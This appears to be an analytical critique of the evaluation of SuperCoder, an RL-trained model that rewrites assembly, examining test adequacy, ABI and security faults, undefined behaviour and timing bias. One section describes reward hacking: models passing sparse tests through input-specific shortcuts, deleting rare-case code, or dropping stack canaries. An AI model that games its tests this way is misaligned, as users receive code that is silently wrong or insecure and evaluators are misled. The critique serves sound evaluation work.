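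Invalid inputs caused many correct solutions to fail in CodeContests. SuperCoder's evaluation mostly avoids this problem, because each expected output comes from the program the model is asked to optimize. But an invalid input can still be a poor test. If n is zero, a loop from 1 to n never runs, and a candidate with a serious error inside the loop will pass. If a third of nine inputs are invalid, six valid ones remain, and the upper bound on the failure rate for valid inputs rises from 28% to 39%.

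The number of tests is another concern. Shypula and colleagues had a median of 82.5 tests per problem in their training set and 104 in their test set, even after removing those that took too long to run. Wei and colleagues used about nine per program. They may have left out most of the available inputs, and they don't explain how they chose the ones they used.

### How often do such tests accept wrong programs?

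Li and colleagues estimated how many accepted programs were wrong in several datasets. For each one, they took 50 problems that their model had apparently solved and examined one accepted program per problem:

| Tests | Average number per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks | 7.8 | 30% |
| APPS, a set of programming problems | 21.0 | 60% |
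| CodeContests, before adding tests | 12.4 | 62% |
| CodeContests, after adding tests | 203.7 | 4% |

The 4% is only two programs out of 50, so the true rate could be as high as 14%. SuperCoder has fewer tests per program than three of these four datasets, but its error rate could still be much lower. The AlphaCode model made up to a million attempts at each CodeContests problem, so a few wrong ones were likely to pass by luck. SuperCoder makes one attempt and starts from correct assembly.

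The share of wrong programs that the tests reject gives a comparison that depends less on the number of attempts. *CodeHacker* (2026) reports this share for C++ submissions to 2,000 contest problems. After the researchers removed invalid inputs, the CodeContests tests apparently rejected about 76% of wrong submissions. CodeContests has about 100 tests per problem, including the invalid ones, so nine tests from the same source would probably reject a smaller share.

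Chambon and colleagues found the original CodeContests tests inadequate for training models to write fast code. They had a language model write ten input generators per problem, took 15 inputs from each generator, and kept the inputs on which human solutions agreed. They added 430,215 correctness tests in total. They also removed unreliable tests, solutions and problems, which left 2,723 of the 12,275 problems.

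Better tests also seem to help training a little. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model separately on the original CodeContests and on a version with new tests, limited to problems where the tests accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones. On a separate benchmark, the model's success rate rose from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium problems and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. Some of this gain may come from the choice of problems.

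### What coverage leaves out

Wei and colleagues argue that the coverage of their tests substantially reduces the risk of undetected errors. On average, the tests for an evaluation program run 96.2% of its lines (line coverage) and trigger 87.3% of the possible outcomes of its conditions (branch coverage). The researchers acknowledge that a formal equivalence checker would be more reliable.

High coverage does help. If no test ever runs a line, a candidate can do anything in its place and still pass. But running a line once doesn't show that the candidate handles it correctly for every value. Consider a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n:

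```c
long long total = 0;
for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++) total += i;
printf("%lld\n", total);
```

The original keeps the total in 64 bits. Suppose a candidate uses a signed 32-bit total and extends it to 64 bits just before printing. This could be faster, because a vector register holds twice as many 32-bit numbers as 64-bit ones. A signed 32-bit number can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and a larger total wraps around to a negative number:

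| n | Original prints | Candidate prints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| 65,535 | 2,147,450,880 | 2,147,450,880 |
| 65,536 | 2,147,516,416 | −2,147,450,880 |

A single test with n = 1 runs every line and both outcomes of the loop condition, so it achieves 100% line and branch coverage. Eight more tests with n below 65,536 would not increase coverage or reveal the error.

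Whether nine tests would reveal the error depends on which inputs they use. If the problem allows n up to 100,000, the candidate is wrong on 34% of inputs, and nine random inputs would all miss the error only 2% of the time. A problem setter would probably include n = 100,000, which would expose the error immediately, but nine tests with n close to 10 would all pass.

Human programmers make similar mistakes. Shypula and colleagues use two contest programs that add the numbers from 1 to n to illustrate the kind of speedup they want from a model. The slower one uses a loop, and the faster one computes `n*(n+1)/2` with n stored as a 32-bit `int`. The multiplication overflows at n = 46,341, although the answer would still fit in 32 bits. The faster program is fine if the contest never allows n that large, but the two programs are not equivalent for every `int`.

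The tests also cover only 87.3% of branches, so about one branch outcome in eight never occurs in any test. A program with four two-way conditions has eight outcomes, so on average a candidate could mishandle one of them and still pass.

Tests that cover all of the original program may also miss parts of the candidate. Wei and colleagues don't say which code they measured coverage on, but it was probably the C source. An assembly loop that processes four numbers at a time needs extra code to handle any left over, and the C source has no such code. If every tested list has a length divisible by four, the extra code never runs, even though the C loop is fully covered.

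### Shortcuts that work only on some inputs

An input-specific shortcut makes a program faster by giving up correctness on some inputs. In the most blatant case, a program could recognize the nine test inputs and print stored outputs without calculating anything.

SuperCoder is unlikely to have learned to give stored answers to the tests. The model cannot see the tests, and training goes through the programs only once. The reward shows whether a candidate passed but does not reveal the inputs or correct outputs, so the model would have to guess the answers before it could be rewarded for storing them.

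Guessing is easy, though, if a program almost always prints the same thing. Suppose a program prints "NO" for 90% of inputs. A candidate that always prints "NO" would pass nine random tests 39% of the time, and it would be very fast. Li and colleagues required each problem's tests to include at least two different outputs to prevent this, but only in the parts of CodeContests that they used for evaluation. Those parts contain no CodeNet problems, so the rule didn't cover the problems in SuperCoder's data. Wei and colleagues don't mention a similar rule.

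A more likely shortcut is code that relies on inputs staying within a certain range. The 32-bit total and the three-term bit counter are both examples.

Training can favor an unsafe optimization even if the tests sometimes catch it. Suppose that replacing 64-bit arithmetic with 32-bit arithmetic makes programs 5% faster but fails a test in 2% of them. A copy of the baseline earns a reward of 1, while the replacement earns an average of 0.98 × 1.05, or about 1.03. Training would then reinforce the replacement, including in programs where it is wrong but passes the tests.

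A candidate can also drop a rare case. SILO did this when it reduced a check for the end of an email to code that always returned 0. Contest programs have many such cases, including empty lists, ties and negative numbers. If the test inputs never trigger one of these cases, the code that handles it only slows the program, and deleting it can increase the reward.

Wei and colleagues don't publish examples of SuperCoder's rewrites, so it is unclear how often the model takes any of these shortcuts. It also has an incentive to avoid them, since copying most of the baseline is a safe way to pass the tests.

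### Do the training and evaluation programs share problems?

Wei and colleagues don't mention splitting their data by contest problem. All submissions to a problem share its test inputs, so a training program and an evaluation program that solve the same problem may have the same inputs.

With a random split, most evaluation programs would share a problem with at least one training program. Shypula and colleagues drew their data from 1,592 CodeNet problems. If SuperCoder's 7,872 training programs were spread evenly over that many problems, each problem would have about five, and over 99% of evaluation programs would overlap in this way. With 4,000 problems, the figure would still be 86%. An uneven spread would change these numbers, but substantial overlap seems likely unless the researchers deliberately prevented it.

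Shypula and colleagues assigned each problem to only one part of their dataset, so no problem appeared in both training and testing. SuperCoder's second evaluation used programs drawn at random, but we can't tell whether they solve problems from the training set, because Wei and colleagues again don't mention the problems.

Overlap between the training and evaluation problems could hide an error that SuperCoder learned in training. Suppose all the tests for a problem use small numbers, and the model learns from training programs that 32-bit arithmetic is good enough for code of that kind. An evaluation program for the same problem would have the same small inputs, so code with this error would pass again. Exposing the error would require new inputs. The overlap wouldn't let SuperCoder look up the answers, though, since it never sees the inputs.

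The overlap should be measurable. Hugging Face's *LLM4Code* page, to which Anjiang Wei contributes, lists a public dataset called `llm_superoptimizer_ds` with about 8,080 rows, close to the 8,072 programs in the paper. Matching its programs to CodeNet's problems would show how many problems appear in both sets. The page also lists `Superoptimizer_Qwen7B`, probably an early version of SuperCoder, so at least one version of the weights seems to be public, although the paper doesn't link to it.

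### How should the 95% pass rate be read?

SuperCoder passed all the tests on 190 of 200 programs. If the 200 programs are a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate is about 91% to 97%.

Wei and colleagues report the rate as 95.0 ± 0.0%. The ± 0.0% covers only the variation between five runs on the same 200 programs. It leaves out the larger uncertainty from the choice of programs.

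Even the range of 91% to 97% may be too narrow, because the calculation treats the programs as independent. Several may solve the same problem in similar ways and so tend to pass or fail together. In the extreme case where the 200 programs form 100 pairs with identical results, the interval widens to about 89% to 98%. This could matter for SuperCoder's small lead over the imitation model, which passed on 92.5%, but not for its much larger lead over its starting model, which passed on 61.4%.

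The interval also describes only how often candidates pass these tests, which is easy to confuse with how often they are correct. Levine summarized the first version's 96% pass rate as "96% still correct code", and Wei and colleagues write that SuperCoder "attains 95.0% correctness". Wei is more careful in the thesis abstract, writing that assembly produced this way "lacks correctness guarantees".

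How many of the 190 are wrong on some untested input? The failures that the tests caught give a very rough idea. If the tests catch a share c of wrong programs, then

wrong programs that pass = wrong programs caught × (1 − c) / c.

SuperCoder produced 192 programs that assembled, and two of them failed a test. If the tests catch 76% of wrong programs, as in *CodeHacker*'s audit of human submissions, we would expect fewer than one wrong program among the 190 that passed. If they catch half, we would expect two, and if they catch only 10%, 18.

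The lower catch rates are plausible for SuperCoder because training discouraged only the errors that tests reveal. The remaining errors could therefore be mostly ones that tests miss. Having only two failures shows that training worked on the visible errors, but hidden errors could still be common.

Claude Opus 4 was not trained against these tests. Of its programs, 77 assembled but then failed, and 103 passed. If the tests catch 76% of wrong programs, about 24 of the 103 would be wrong. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the 77 failures must have been crashes or other obvious errors that almost any test would catch.

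More tests would give a much better estimate, and the original programs are available to supply the correct outputs. One could generate 3,000 valid inputs for each problem, run both the baseline and the candidate on them, and compare the outputs. For all 190 programs, this would take about 1.1 million runs, or about 20 minutes at one millisecond per run. The inputs should include the largest allowed values and other edge cases, because random inputs can still miss rare ones. For example, SILO's faulty email check fails on only one random input in 32,768, so 3,000 random tests would miss the error about 91% of the time.

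## What can be wrong with assembly that prints the right output?

More tests of the same kind would miss some faults. A candidate can print the right answer for every input the contest allows but still corrupt a value that another function needs, or lack a check that would stop an attack. The original C program can also be at fault, because a program with undefined behavior has no single correct output to match.

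### Breaking the calling convention

On Linux, x86-64 programs follow a calling convention called the System V ABI. Princeton University's *The System V AMD64 Function Call Conventions* summarizes its rules on registers:

- The caller puts the first six arguments in %rdi, %rsi, %rdx, %rcx, %r8 and %r9, in that order.
- The called function puts its result in %rax.
- The called function must leave %rbx, %rbp and %r12 to %r15 unchanged, or save their contents and restore them before it returns.

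At the moment of the call, the stack pointer, %rsp, must also be a multiple of 16. If the function takes a varying number of arguments, as `printf` does, %al (the lowest byte of %rax) must hold the number of vector registers that contain arguments, or a higher number up to 8. Floating-point arguments go in vector registers, so 0 is enough for a program that prints only whole numbers or text.

The following function adds up a list of 64-bit numbers. It gets the right answer but overwrites %rbx. The list's address is in %rdi and its length, at least 1, is in %rsi:

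```
total:  xorl  %ebx, %ebx     # sum = 0
.L1:    addq  (%rdi), %rbx   # add the next number
        addq  $8, %rdi       # move on to the one after it
        decq  %rsi           # one fewer to go
        jne   .L1            # repeat until none are left
        movq  %rbx, %rax     # return the sum
        ret
```

A test that looks only at the sum would pass. But suppose the caller has three lists to add up and counts them down in %ebx, the lower half of %rbx, as the convention allows:

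```
        movl  $3, %ebx       # three lists to go
.NEXT:  ...                  # load the next list's address and length
        call  total
        decl  %ebx           # one list fewer to go
        jne   .NEXT          # repeat until none are left
```

If the first list adds up to 10, the counter is 10 after the call instead of 3. Every call overwrites the counter this way, so the caller stops only after a list that adds up to 1. If none of the three lists adds up to 1, the caller continues past the last one and treats whatever is in memory there as a fourth list. The function could avoid this by keeping the sum in %rax, or by saving %rbx at the start and restoring it at the end.

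The same mistake in `main` would probably never cause trouble. A start-up function in the C library calls `main` and passes its return value to `exit`, which ends the program, so nothing uses the old value of %rbx after `main` returns.

SuperCoder's data consist of complete programs, and in many of them gcc has probably inlined all the other functions into `main`. For these programs, passing the tests is almost no evidence that the code preserves registers. The code could fail if someone moves it into a library.

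A misaligned stack can also go unnoticed. A `call` pushes an 8-byte return address, so %rsp is 8 away from a multiple of 16 when a function starts. In the divisor search that Wei and colleagues published, gcc reserves 24 bytes for variables and a canary that seem to need only 16, because 8 + 24 is a multiple of 16. If a rewrite reserved 16 bytes, it would call `printf` with a misaligned stack.

A misaligned stack causes a crash only if the called function uses an instruction such as `movaps`, which requires an address that is a multiple of 16. Only some builds of the C library use such instructions in `scanf`, so a candidate can pass every test on one machine and crash after a system update.

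The rule on %al is similar. Both versions of the divisor search contain `xorl %eax, %eax` just before they print, which sets the count to 0. A rewrite without that line would usually still print whole numbers correctly. If the program printed a decimal number and %al happened to be 0, `printf` would ignore the vector registers and print an unrelated value.

A candidate can also rely on a library function to preserve a register that it's allowed to overwrite. A called function may overwrite nine general registers, all except %rsp and those on the preserved list. If a particular version of `puts` doesn't change %r10, a candidate that keeps a value there across the call will pass its tests until the library changes.

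### Missing unwind data

gcc's assembly also contains lines that are not instructions. Those that start with `.cfi` describe the stack, and the assembler turns them into unwind data, a table that shows where to find the return address at each point in a function. A debugger uses this table to list which function called which. The C++ runtime uses it to pass an exception up through the calling functions until one of them handles it.

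A contest program in C doesn't need unwind data to print its answer. In the divisor search, gcc's version has two `.cfi` lines, which describe how to unwind the stack, just before the return, while the published part of Claude Opus 4's rewrite has none.

Losing unwind data could matter in a library. Suppose a C++ program passes its own comparison function to a library's sorting function, and the comparison function throws an exception. If the sorting function has no unwind data, the runtime can't get past it and ends the program, even though the caller has code to handle the exception. Canceling a thread can also involve unwinding its stack. For multithreaded C programs, the Open Source Security Foundation's *Compiler Options Hardening Guide for C and C++* (2025) recommends the option -fexceptions, which makes gcc generate the necessary data.

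### What the tests caught in GPT-4o's code

The tests catch many low-level mistakes, and they rejected nearly all of GPT-4o's assembly. Most of the errors Wei and colleagues found in that assembly break the program as soon as it runs. If %rsi doesn't hold the address of a variable when the program calls `scanf`, the input goes to the wrong place or the program crashes. If a function frees less stack space than it allocated, `ret` jumps to a wrong address. A changed calculation directly affects the output.

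If a rewrite leaves out the canary's setup, as GPT-4o's often did, but keeps the check, the check compares the secret with whatever was already on the stack. The program then almost always stops with an error and fails the tests. If the rewrite leaves out both the setup and the check, the program works normally on every valid input, so it passes.

### A word too long for its buffer

This C program reads a word and prints it:

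```c
int main(void) {
    char word[8];
    scanf("%s", word);
    puts(word);
    return 0;
}
```

The buffer has room for seven letters, because C marks the end of a text with a zero byte. `scanf` doesn't know how long the buffer is and writes the whole word, whatever its length. With a canary, the assembly looks roughly like this:

```
main:   subq  $24, %rsp         # reserve 24 bytes
        movq  %fs:40, %rax      # fetch the secret value
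        movq  %rax, 8(%rsp)     # store it just above the buffer
        movq  %rsp, %rsi        # tell scanf where the buffer is
        leaq  .FMT(%rip), %rdi  # the format, "%s"
        xorl  %eax, %eax        # no vector registers
        call  scanf
        movq  %rsp, %rdi        # tell puts where the word is
        call  puts
        movq  8(%rsp), %rax     # read the canary back
        subq  %fs:40, %rax      # compare it with the secret
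        jne   .BAD              # stop if they differ
        xorl  %eax, %eax        # return 0
        addq  $24, %rsp         # give the 24 bytes back
        ret
.BAD:   call  __stack_chk_fail  # report the overflow and stop
```

The buffer takes up bytes 0 to 7 above %rsp, the canary 8 to 15, and unused space 16 to 23. The return address starts at byte 24. The canary's value is set at run time (Red Hat, 2022), so an attacker presumably doesn't know it and can't write the correct value back.

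Suppose a rewrite leaves out the six instructions that set up the canary, check it and report an error, but still reserves 24 bytes. The two versions then behave as follows:

| Length of word | With the canary | Without the canary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 letters | Ends normally | Ends normally |
| 8 letters | Ends normally | Ends normally |
| 9 to 23 letters | Stops with an error | Ends normally |
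| 24 letters or more | Stops with an error | Returns to a corrupted address |

The word "apple" needs six bytes, so it fits. An eight-letter word overflows by one byte, but that byte is zero and overwrites the first byte of the canary, which is always zero on Linux, so neither version detects the overflow. With 9 to 23 letters, the version without a canary overwrites only unused space and still prints the right word.

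With 30 letters, the last six overwrite the part of the return address that matters. An attacker who picks those six carefully can choose which instruction `main` returns to. Other defenses, such as placing the program at a random address each time it starts, make this harder.

A test with a 30-letter word might not reveal the difference either. When a script captures a program's output, the C library usually keeps the text in memory until the program ends normally. Both versions would lose the text, so a script that compares only the text, and not how the program ended, would treat them as equal.

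Another line, at the end of gcc's assembly, marks the stack as memory that the processor must not run as code. According to OpenSSF, if the marking is missing, the system has to assume that the program may need an executable stack. An attacker might then put instructions into the overlong input itself. A rewrite that drops this line prints the same output and runs at the same speed.

Reading past the end of an array is another memory error that tests can miss. A loop that loads four numbers at a time may load one or two beyond the end and ignore them. The result is correct unless the array lies just before memory that the program isn't allowed to read, in which case the program crashes.

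### Checked library calls

gcc can also replace some library calls with checked versions, whose names usually end in `_chk`. For example, `strcpy` copies a text without looking at the size of the destination. Its checked version receives the size as an extra argument and stops the program if the text doesn't fit. The GNU C Library's *Source Fortification* lists the functions with such versions. `scanf` is not on the list, so the canary is the only one of the two protections that applies to the word example.

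`__printf_chk` guards against a different attack. In `printf`, `%n` writes the number of characters printed so far to an address taken from the arguments. If a program uses an attacker's text as its format string, the attacker can use `%n` to change memory. According to a comment in the GNU C Library's *printf_chk.c*, the checked version can allow `%n` only in format strings stored in read-only memory, where an attacker can't put text.

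In a bug report to Red Hat, for example, a small program used its command-line argument as the `printf` format, and someone ran it with an argument that contained `%n`. The checked `printf` stopped the program with the message "%n in writable segment detected". A similar program that called `warn`, which lacked the check, crashed.

The two functions print the same text on harmless calls, as the Linux Foundation's *Linux Standard Base Core Specification, Generic Part* requires. The format string in the divisor search is a constant, so Claude Opus 4's switch to plain `printf` probably removed no protection.

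In the call to `__printf_chk`, gcc passes 1 as the first argument, which corresponds to level 2 of these checks. OpenSSF says level 2 is the default in Ubuntu 22.04's gcc, whereas the GCC project's own releases leave such protections off. Wei and colleagues probably used a compiler from a Linux distribution, so their "gcc -O3" baseline included security features that are not part of -O3.

### Is it legitimate to remove the canary?

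About a quarter of Claude Opus 4's correct rewrites removed the stack canary. This is arguably a valid optimization, because the C standard sets no requirements for a program that has written past the end of an array, so removing the canary doesn't violate the standard. gcc also omits the canary if the user turns the protection off.

On the other hand, the user didn't turn the protection off. The baseline stops when the word has 12 letters, but the rewrite continues with damaged memory. OpenSSF accepts that developers may leave out protections that hurt performance if a program handles only trusted data. That decision requires knowing where the input comes from, and SuperCoder's prompt doesn't include that information.

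The loss also depends on what the canary was protecting. According to GCC's *Program Instrumentation Options*, the basic setting adds canaries to functions with buffers of at least 8 bytes. A stronger setting, -fstack-protector-strong, also covers functions that have any local array or use the address of a local variable. LWN, a Linux news site, reports that Google's Chrome OS team had been protecting every function, and that the stronger setting was meant to protect more functions than the basic one without protecting them all.

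Under this setting, `scanf("%d", &n)` is enough for the compiler to add a canary to `main`, because `&n` is the address of a local variable. But `%d` always writes exactly four bytes, so no input can make it overflow `n`. The divisor search seems to be a similar case, since its stack space has only eight bytes below the canary, probably for the numbers it reads. Removing the canary there has little or no effect on security, but removing it from a program that reads words into an array could make an attack possible.

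Removing the canary is harmless in most contest programs, but it saves almost no time, as in the divisor search. Replacing checked library calls with plain ones saves little too, since OpenSSF puts the overhead of checked calls at levels 1 and 2 at about 0.1%. Removing a canary would save the most time, and be most dangerous, in a small library function that handles untrusted text millions of times.

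### Undefined behavior in the original program

Wei and colleagues assume that a C program and its baseline have the same meaning. This holds as long as the program has no undefined behavior. Consider this function:

```c
int bigger(int x) {
    int y = x + 1;
    return y > x;
}
```

The largest `int` is 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to it is undefined. gcc -O3 may therefore assume that this never happens. Since x + 1 is greater than x in every other case, it can skip the addition:

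```
bigger: movl  $1, %eax       # return 1
        ret
```

Without optimization, gcc does the addition. Tidied up, the code is equivalent to this:

```
bigger: leal  1(%rdi), %edx  # y = x + 1
        xorl  %eax, %eax     # answer = 0
        cmpl  %edi, %edx     # compare y with x
        setg  %al            # answer = 1 if y is greater
        ret
```

For the largest `int`, the sum wraps around to a negative number and the function returns 0. Both versions are correct translations of the C code, but they give different answers, so they can't both be equivalent to the source.

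The expected outputs in SuperCoder's tests come from running the original submissions. Wei and colleagues don't say which optimization level they used for those runs. If they compiled without optimization, a test with the largest `int` would expect 0, and the gcc -O3 baseline would fail it. If they used -O3, the test would expect 1 and reject the second version, even though C allows that version.

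Other kinds of undefined behavior can make the output depend on leftover values. Suppose a program looks for the largest number in a list but never sets a starting value for its variable `max`. The result may depend on what was already in a register or on the stack. A candidate that uses the stack differently could print something else and fail, although the fault is in the C code.

It is unclear how many of SuperCoder's programs have such faults, but there are two reasons to expect some. Many CodeNet submissions give wrong answers, and undefined behavior is a common cause of them. About a third of the inputs in AlphaCode's dataset break the rules of their contest problem. A program with an array for 100 numbers may be fine on every valid input and still write past the end of the array on an invalid one.

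### Refinement instead of equivalence

Compiler researchers deal with undefined behavior by asking for refinement: the new program may do only what the old one was allowed to do. Let S(x) be the set of all outputs that the C standard allows for input x. A candidate P′ refines the C program if

P′(x) is in S(x) for every x.

For most inputs, S(x) contains one output, and the candidate has to produce it. For some inputs, it contains several. For example, C doesn't fix the order in which a function call's arguments are evaluated, so if two arguments each read a number from the input, either may read first, and both results are allowed. If x triggers undefined behavior, S(x) contains every possible output.

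Strict equivalence, P′(x) = P(x) for every x, requires the generated assembly to match the baseline even on inputs for which the C program's behavior is undefined.

Suppose a contest program adds the numbers from 1 to n in a signed 32-bit `int`. One candidate keeps the total in 64 bits and prints it in full. Another computes n × (n + 1) / 2 in 32 bits:

| n | Baseline prints | 64-bit total | 32-bit formula |
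|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| 50,000 | 1,250,025,000 | 1,250,025,000 | −897,458,648 |
| 65,536 | −2,147,450,880 | 2,147,516,416 | 32,768 |

At n = 65,536 the original total overflows, so C allows all three outputs in the last row. The 64-bit candidate is a refinement of the C program because it matches the original wherever the original is defined, but it is not equivalent to the baseline. The formula is neither a refinement of the program nor equivalent to the baseline, because it gives the wrong output at n = 50,000, where the original is well defined.

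Checking only with tests can misjudge both candidates. A test with n = 65,536 rejects the 64-bit candidate, a valid optimization. If no test uses n above 1,000, the check accepts the formula, even though it is not a valid optimization.

The right requirement depends on what the user wants to keep. Refinement is enough for a user who would accept any correct compilation of the C code, but one who has relied on a particular binary for years may want its exact behavior, including its response to bad input. Removing the canary satisfies refinement but doesn't preserve exact behavior, because the versions with and without it respond differently to a 12-letter word.

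Neither formula covers the calling convention if P(x) means only the printed output. For a library function, P(x) also has to include the preserved registers, the stack pointer and any memory the caller may read afterwards.

### Cheap checks

Short of a formal proof, several inexpensive checks could find many of these faults:

| Check | What it can find | Works on finished assembly? |
|---|---|---|
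| Known values in the preserved registers | Overwritten registers, wrong stack pointer | Yes |
| Wrappers around library functions | Misaligned stack, wrong %al, values left in unsafe registers | Yes |
| Text search against the baseline | Missing canaries, checked calls, unwind data or stack marking | Yes |
| Overlong and other invalid inputs | Different responses to bad input | Yes |
| Unreadable memory after each array | Reads or writes past the end | Yes, if the tester supplies the array |
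| AddressSanitizer | Memory errors in the C program | No |
| UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer | Many kinds of undefined behavior in the C program | No |
| Several processors | Instructions that are missing or work differently | Yes |

A test function of a few instructions can check whether a candidate preserves the required registers. It puts known values in %rbx, %rbp and %r12 to %r15, records %rsp, calls the candidate, and then checks that all seven registers are unchanged. It can test `main` the same way if `main` is renamed. The check would catch the violation in `total` on the first call, but it can miss one on a path that the test inputs don't exercise.

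Wrappers check calls in the other direction, from the candidate to functions such as `printf`. The wrapper for `printf` first checks %rsp and %al, then calls the real function. Before returning, it puts meaningless values in the registers that `printf` is allowed to overwrite, except for %rax, which holds the result. A candidate that wrongly relied on one of those registers keeping its value would then probably fail its test.

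Testing with more random inputs can expose wrong calculations, but it won't expose a missing stack canary if every input is valid. To catch that, a tester has to include words too long for the buffer and compare how the programs end as well as what they print. Searching the assembly for `__stack_chk_fail` takes less work, but finding it doesn't prove that every return has a check before it.

AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer add checks to a program as it is compiled from C source. According to GCC's documentation, AddressSanitizer adds them to instructions that access memory, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer adds them to various computations. If a user turns these tools on but gives gcc a finished assembly file, gcc adds no checks. The option that adds canaries doesn't work on assembly files either, so running the file through gcc again can't restore a canary that a rewrite has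 removed.

Undefined behavior is hard to detect in assembly. In C, overflow is undefined for signed numbers and well defined for unsigned ones, but both additions compile to the same `addl` instruction, so a tool can't determine from the assembly which kind the programmer meant.

The sanitizers would still be useful on the original C programs. Running them on every existing test would mean about 1,800 runs for the evaluation set and 70,000 for the training set, which would take a few minutes at a few milliseconds per run. The researchers could then drop any test that triggers an error. They would have to check the error messages, because UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer by default lets a program continue after an error, and the program can still exit with a success code. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer also doesn't detect uninitialized variables.

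Valgrind, which checks a finished program while running it on a simulated processor, can fill part of this gap. It finds many uses of unset values and many bad accesses to memory from `malloc`, without needing the source. However, it misses most overflows of arrays on the stack and makes programs run many times slower.

Candidates can also depend on instructions that some processors lack, which running them on several processors would expose. An older chip without `popcnt` stops the program with an error, which is easy to notice. `lzcnt`, which counts the zeros before the highest 1 in a number, is more dangerous because processors that lack it run a different instruction, `bsr`, instead. For the 64-bit number 5, a newer chip returns 61 and an older one returns 2 with no error.

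## How should a measured speedup over gcc -O3 be read?

SuperCoder's speedups are too consistent to be random timing error, but their cause is less certain. Wei and colleagues compared each rewrite with a single build of the original program. They don't report which processor they used, or any check that two identical programs are measured as equally fast.

### What the measured time includes

For each test input, Wei and colleagues used hyperfine to do three warm-up runs and then average the times of ten more. The warm-up runs load the program file and the C library into memory, so reading from disk doesn't distort the timed runs.

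hyperfine measures the clock time of the whole process. Linux has to create the process, load the program and connect it to the C library before `main` begins. These steps take about the same time however good the assembly is.

By default, hyperfine makes at least ten runs and continues for at least three seconds, so a program that takes 1 ms would get well over ten runs. Ten runs take only about 10 ms, so a single disturbance, such as another program starting up, can affect all of them, and averaging doesn't remove an error they all share. Three seconds per input would have taken about an hour and a half for the 200 evaluation programs, but more than two days for one pass through the training programs.

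By default, hyperfine runs each command through a shell and subtracts the measured time of an empty shell command from the result. According to its documentation, this correction adds a lot of noise for commands that take less than 5 ms, and the option -N avoids it by running the program directly.

Suppose the shell takes 0.8 ms and the program 1.0 ms. Hyperfine estimates the shell's time and subtracts it from the total. If it estimates 0.75 ms when timing the baseline and 0.85 ms when timing an identical candidate, it reports 1.05 ms and 0.95 ms, so the candidate appears to be 1.11 times as fast. The error cancels if a single hyperfine call times both programs, because they share one estimate. Most contest programs in C probably take less than 5 ms on small inputs, and Wei and colleagues don't mention using -N or timing both programs in one call.

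The measured speedup also depends on how the results for the nine or so inputs are combined. The paper's formula divides the baseline's total time on the test set by the candidate's, but Wei writes in the thesis that the speedup is averaged across inputs. Suppose eight inputs take 1 ms with both versions, and a ninth takes 10 ms with the baseline and 5 ms with the candidate. Dividing the total times gives 18 / 13, or 1.38. Averaging the nine speedups gives 1.11, because each short input counts as much as the long one.

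### Start-up time limits the speedup

If a program takes 1.0 ms and 0.7 ms of that is start-up, removing the whole calculation would leave 0.7 ms. The speedup can't exceed 1.0 / 0.7, or 1.43. In general, if start-up makes up a share f of the baseline's time and the rest becomes k times as fast, then

speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / k).

| Start-up share | Calculation 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast | No calculation left |
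|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 20 |
| 30% | 1.54 | 2.70 | 3.33 |
| 70% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |

Time spent inside library functions such as `scanf` and `printf` has much the same effect, since both versions usually call the same library.

Start-up time therefore makes any real improvement look smaller. It also makes a large measured speedup harder to explain, because the calculation must have sped up by much more than the whole program. Wei and colleagues give no running times, but their comparison of gcc's optimization levels allows a rough estimate of start-up's share. The evaluation programs run 2.65 times as fast at -O3 as at -O0. If -O3 makes the calculation in a typical program four times as fast, start-up must account for about 45% of the time at -O3. To reach SuperCoder's median speedup of 1.35, the calculation would then have to run 1.9 times as fast as it does at -O3.

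The assumption that -O3 makes the calculation four times as fast is a guess. If -O3 makes it only three times as fast, start-up takes about 18% of the -O3 program's run time, and a total speedup of 1.35 over -O3 requires a calculation 1.5 times as fast. Timing an empty C program on the same machine would replace the guess with a measurement of start-up time.

### What counting slower results as 1 does

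Counting failed or slower candidates as a speedup of 1 makes sense for a user who knows the true running times. When timings are noisy, it makes random error look like a speedup.

Suppose a model returns every baseline unchanged, and the measured speedups vary normally around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The half that fall below 1 are counted as 1, and the other half average 1.08. Measurement noise alone therefore produces a reported speedup of 1.04.

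Picking the fastest of eight candidates by the same timings has a larger effect. The highest of eight normally distributed values is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so eight copies of the baseline would show an average speedup of 1.14 from noise alone.

| Standard deviation of the ratio | Reported average, one candidate | Reported average, best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
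| 0.1 | 1.04 | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 1.12 | 1.43 |

SuperCoder's average speedup rises from 1.46 to 1.93 when the fastest of eight candidates is kept for each program. If all eight were equally fast and the timings had an error of 10%, picking the fastest measurement would still raise the average to about 1.67, which would account for a little under half of the reported rise. Timing each selected candidate again and reporting only the second result would remove this effect, but Wei and colleagues don't mention doing so.

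Real timing errors are also lopsided, since interruptions only make a program slower. Suppose nine runs take 1.0 ms and a tenth takes 3.0 ms because the machine was busy, so the average is 1.2 ms. If the slow run is one of the baseline's, an identical candidate gets a speedup of 1.2. If it is one of the candidate's, the ratio is 0.83 but counts as 1, so the two errors don't cancel. The timing tool, hyperfine, also reports the fastest run and warns about outliers, so the researchers could check how often this happened.

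However, random error around a speedup of 1 can't produce SuperCoder's results. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and no real change, the 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile would be 1.00, 1.00 and 1.07, but SuperCoder's are 1.17, 1.35 and 1.64. About 150 of its 190 correct programs had a speedup of at least 1.17. Something about the code or the measurement conditions made most of them run faster than the baseline.

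The starting model's results also suggest that random errors were small. It passed the tests on about 123 programs, probably often by copying or nearly copying the baseline. If the measured speedups on these programs had varied around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the model's 75th-percentile speedup would have been about 1.02. The reported value is 1.00, which suggests errors of about 2% or less. The errors could be larger if the model's rewrites tended to be slightly slower than the baseline, because the rule would then hide most of the variation.

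### Why the average is less stable than the median

Wei gives confidence intervals for SuperCoder's percentiles over the same five runs as for the average:

| Measure | Speedup |
|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 1.17 ± 0.03 |
| Median | 1.35 ± 0.04 |
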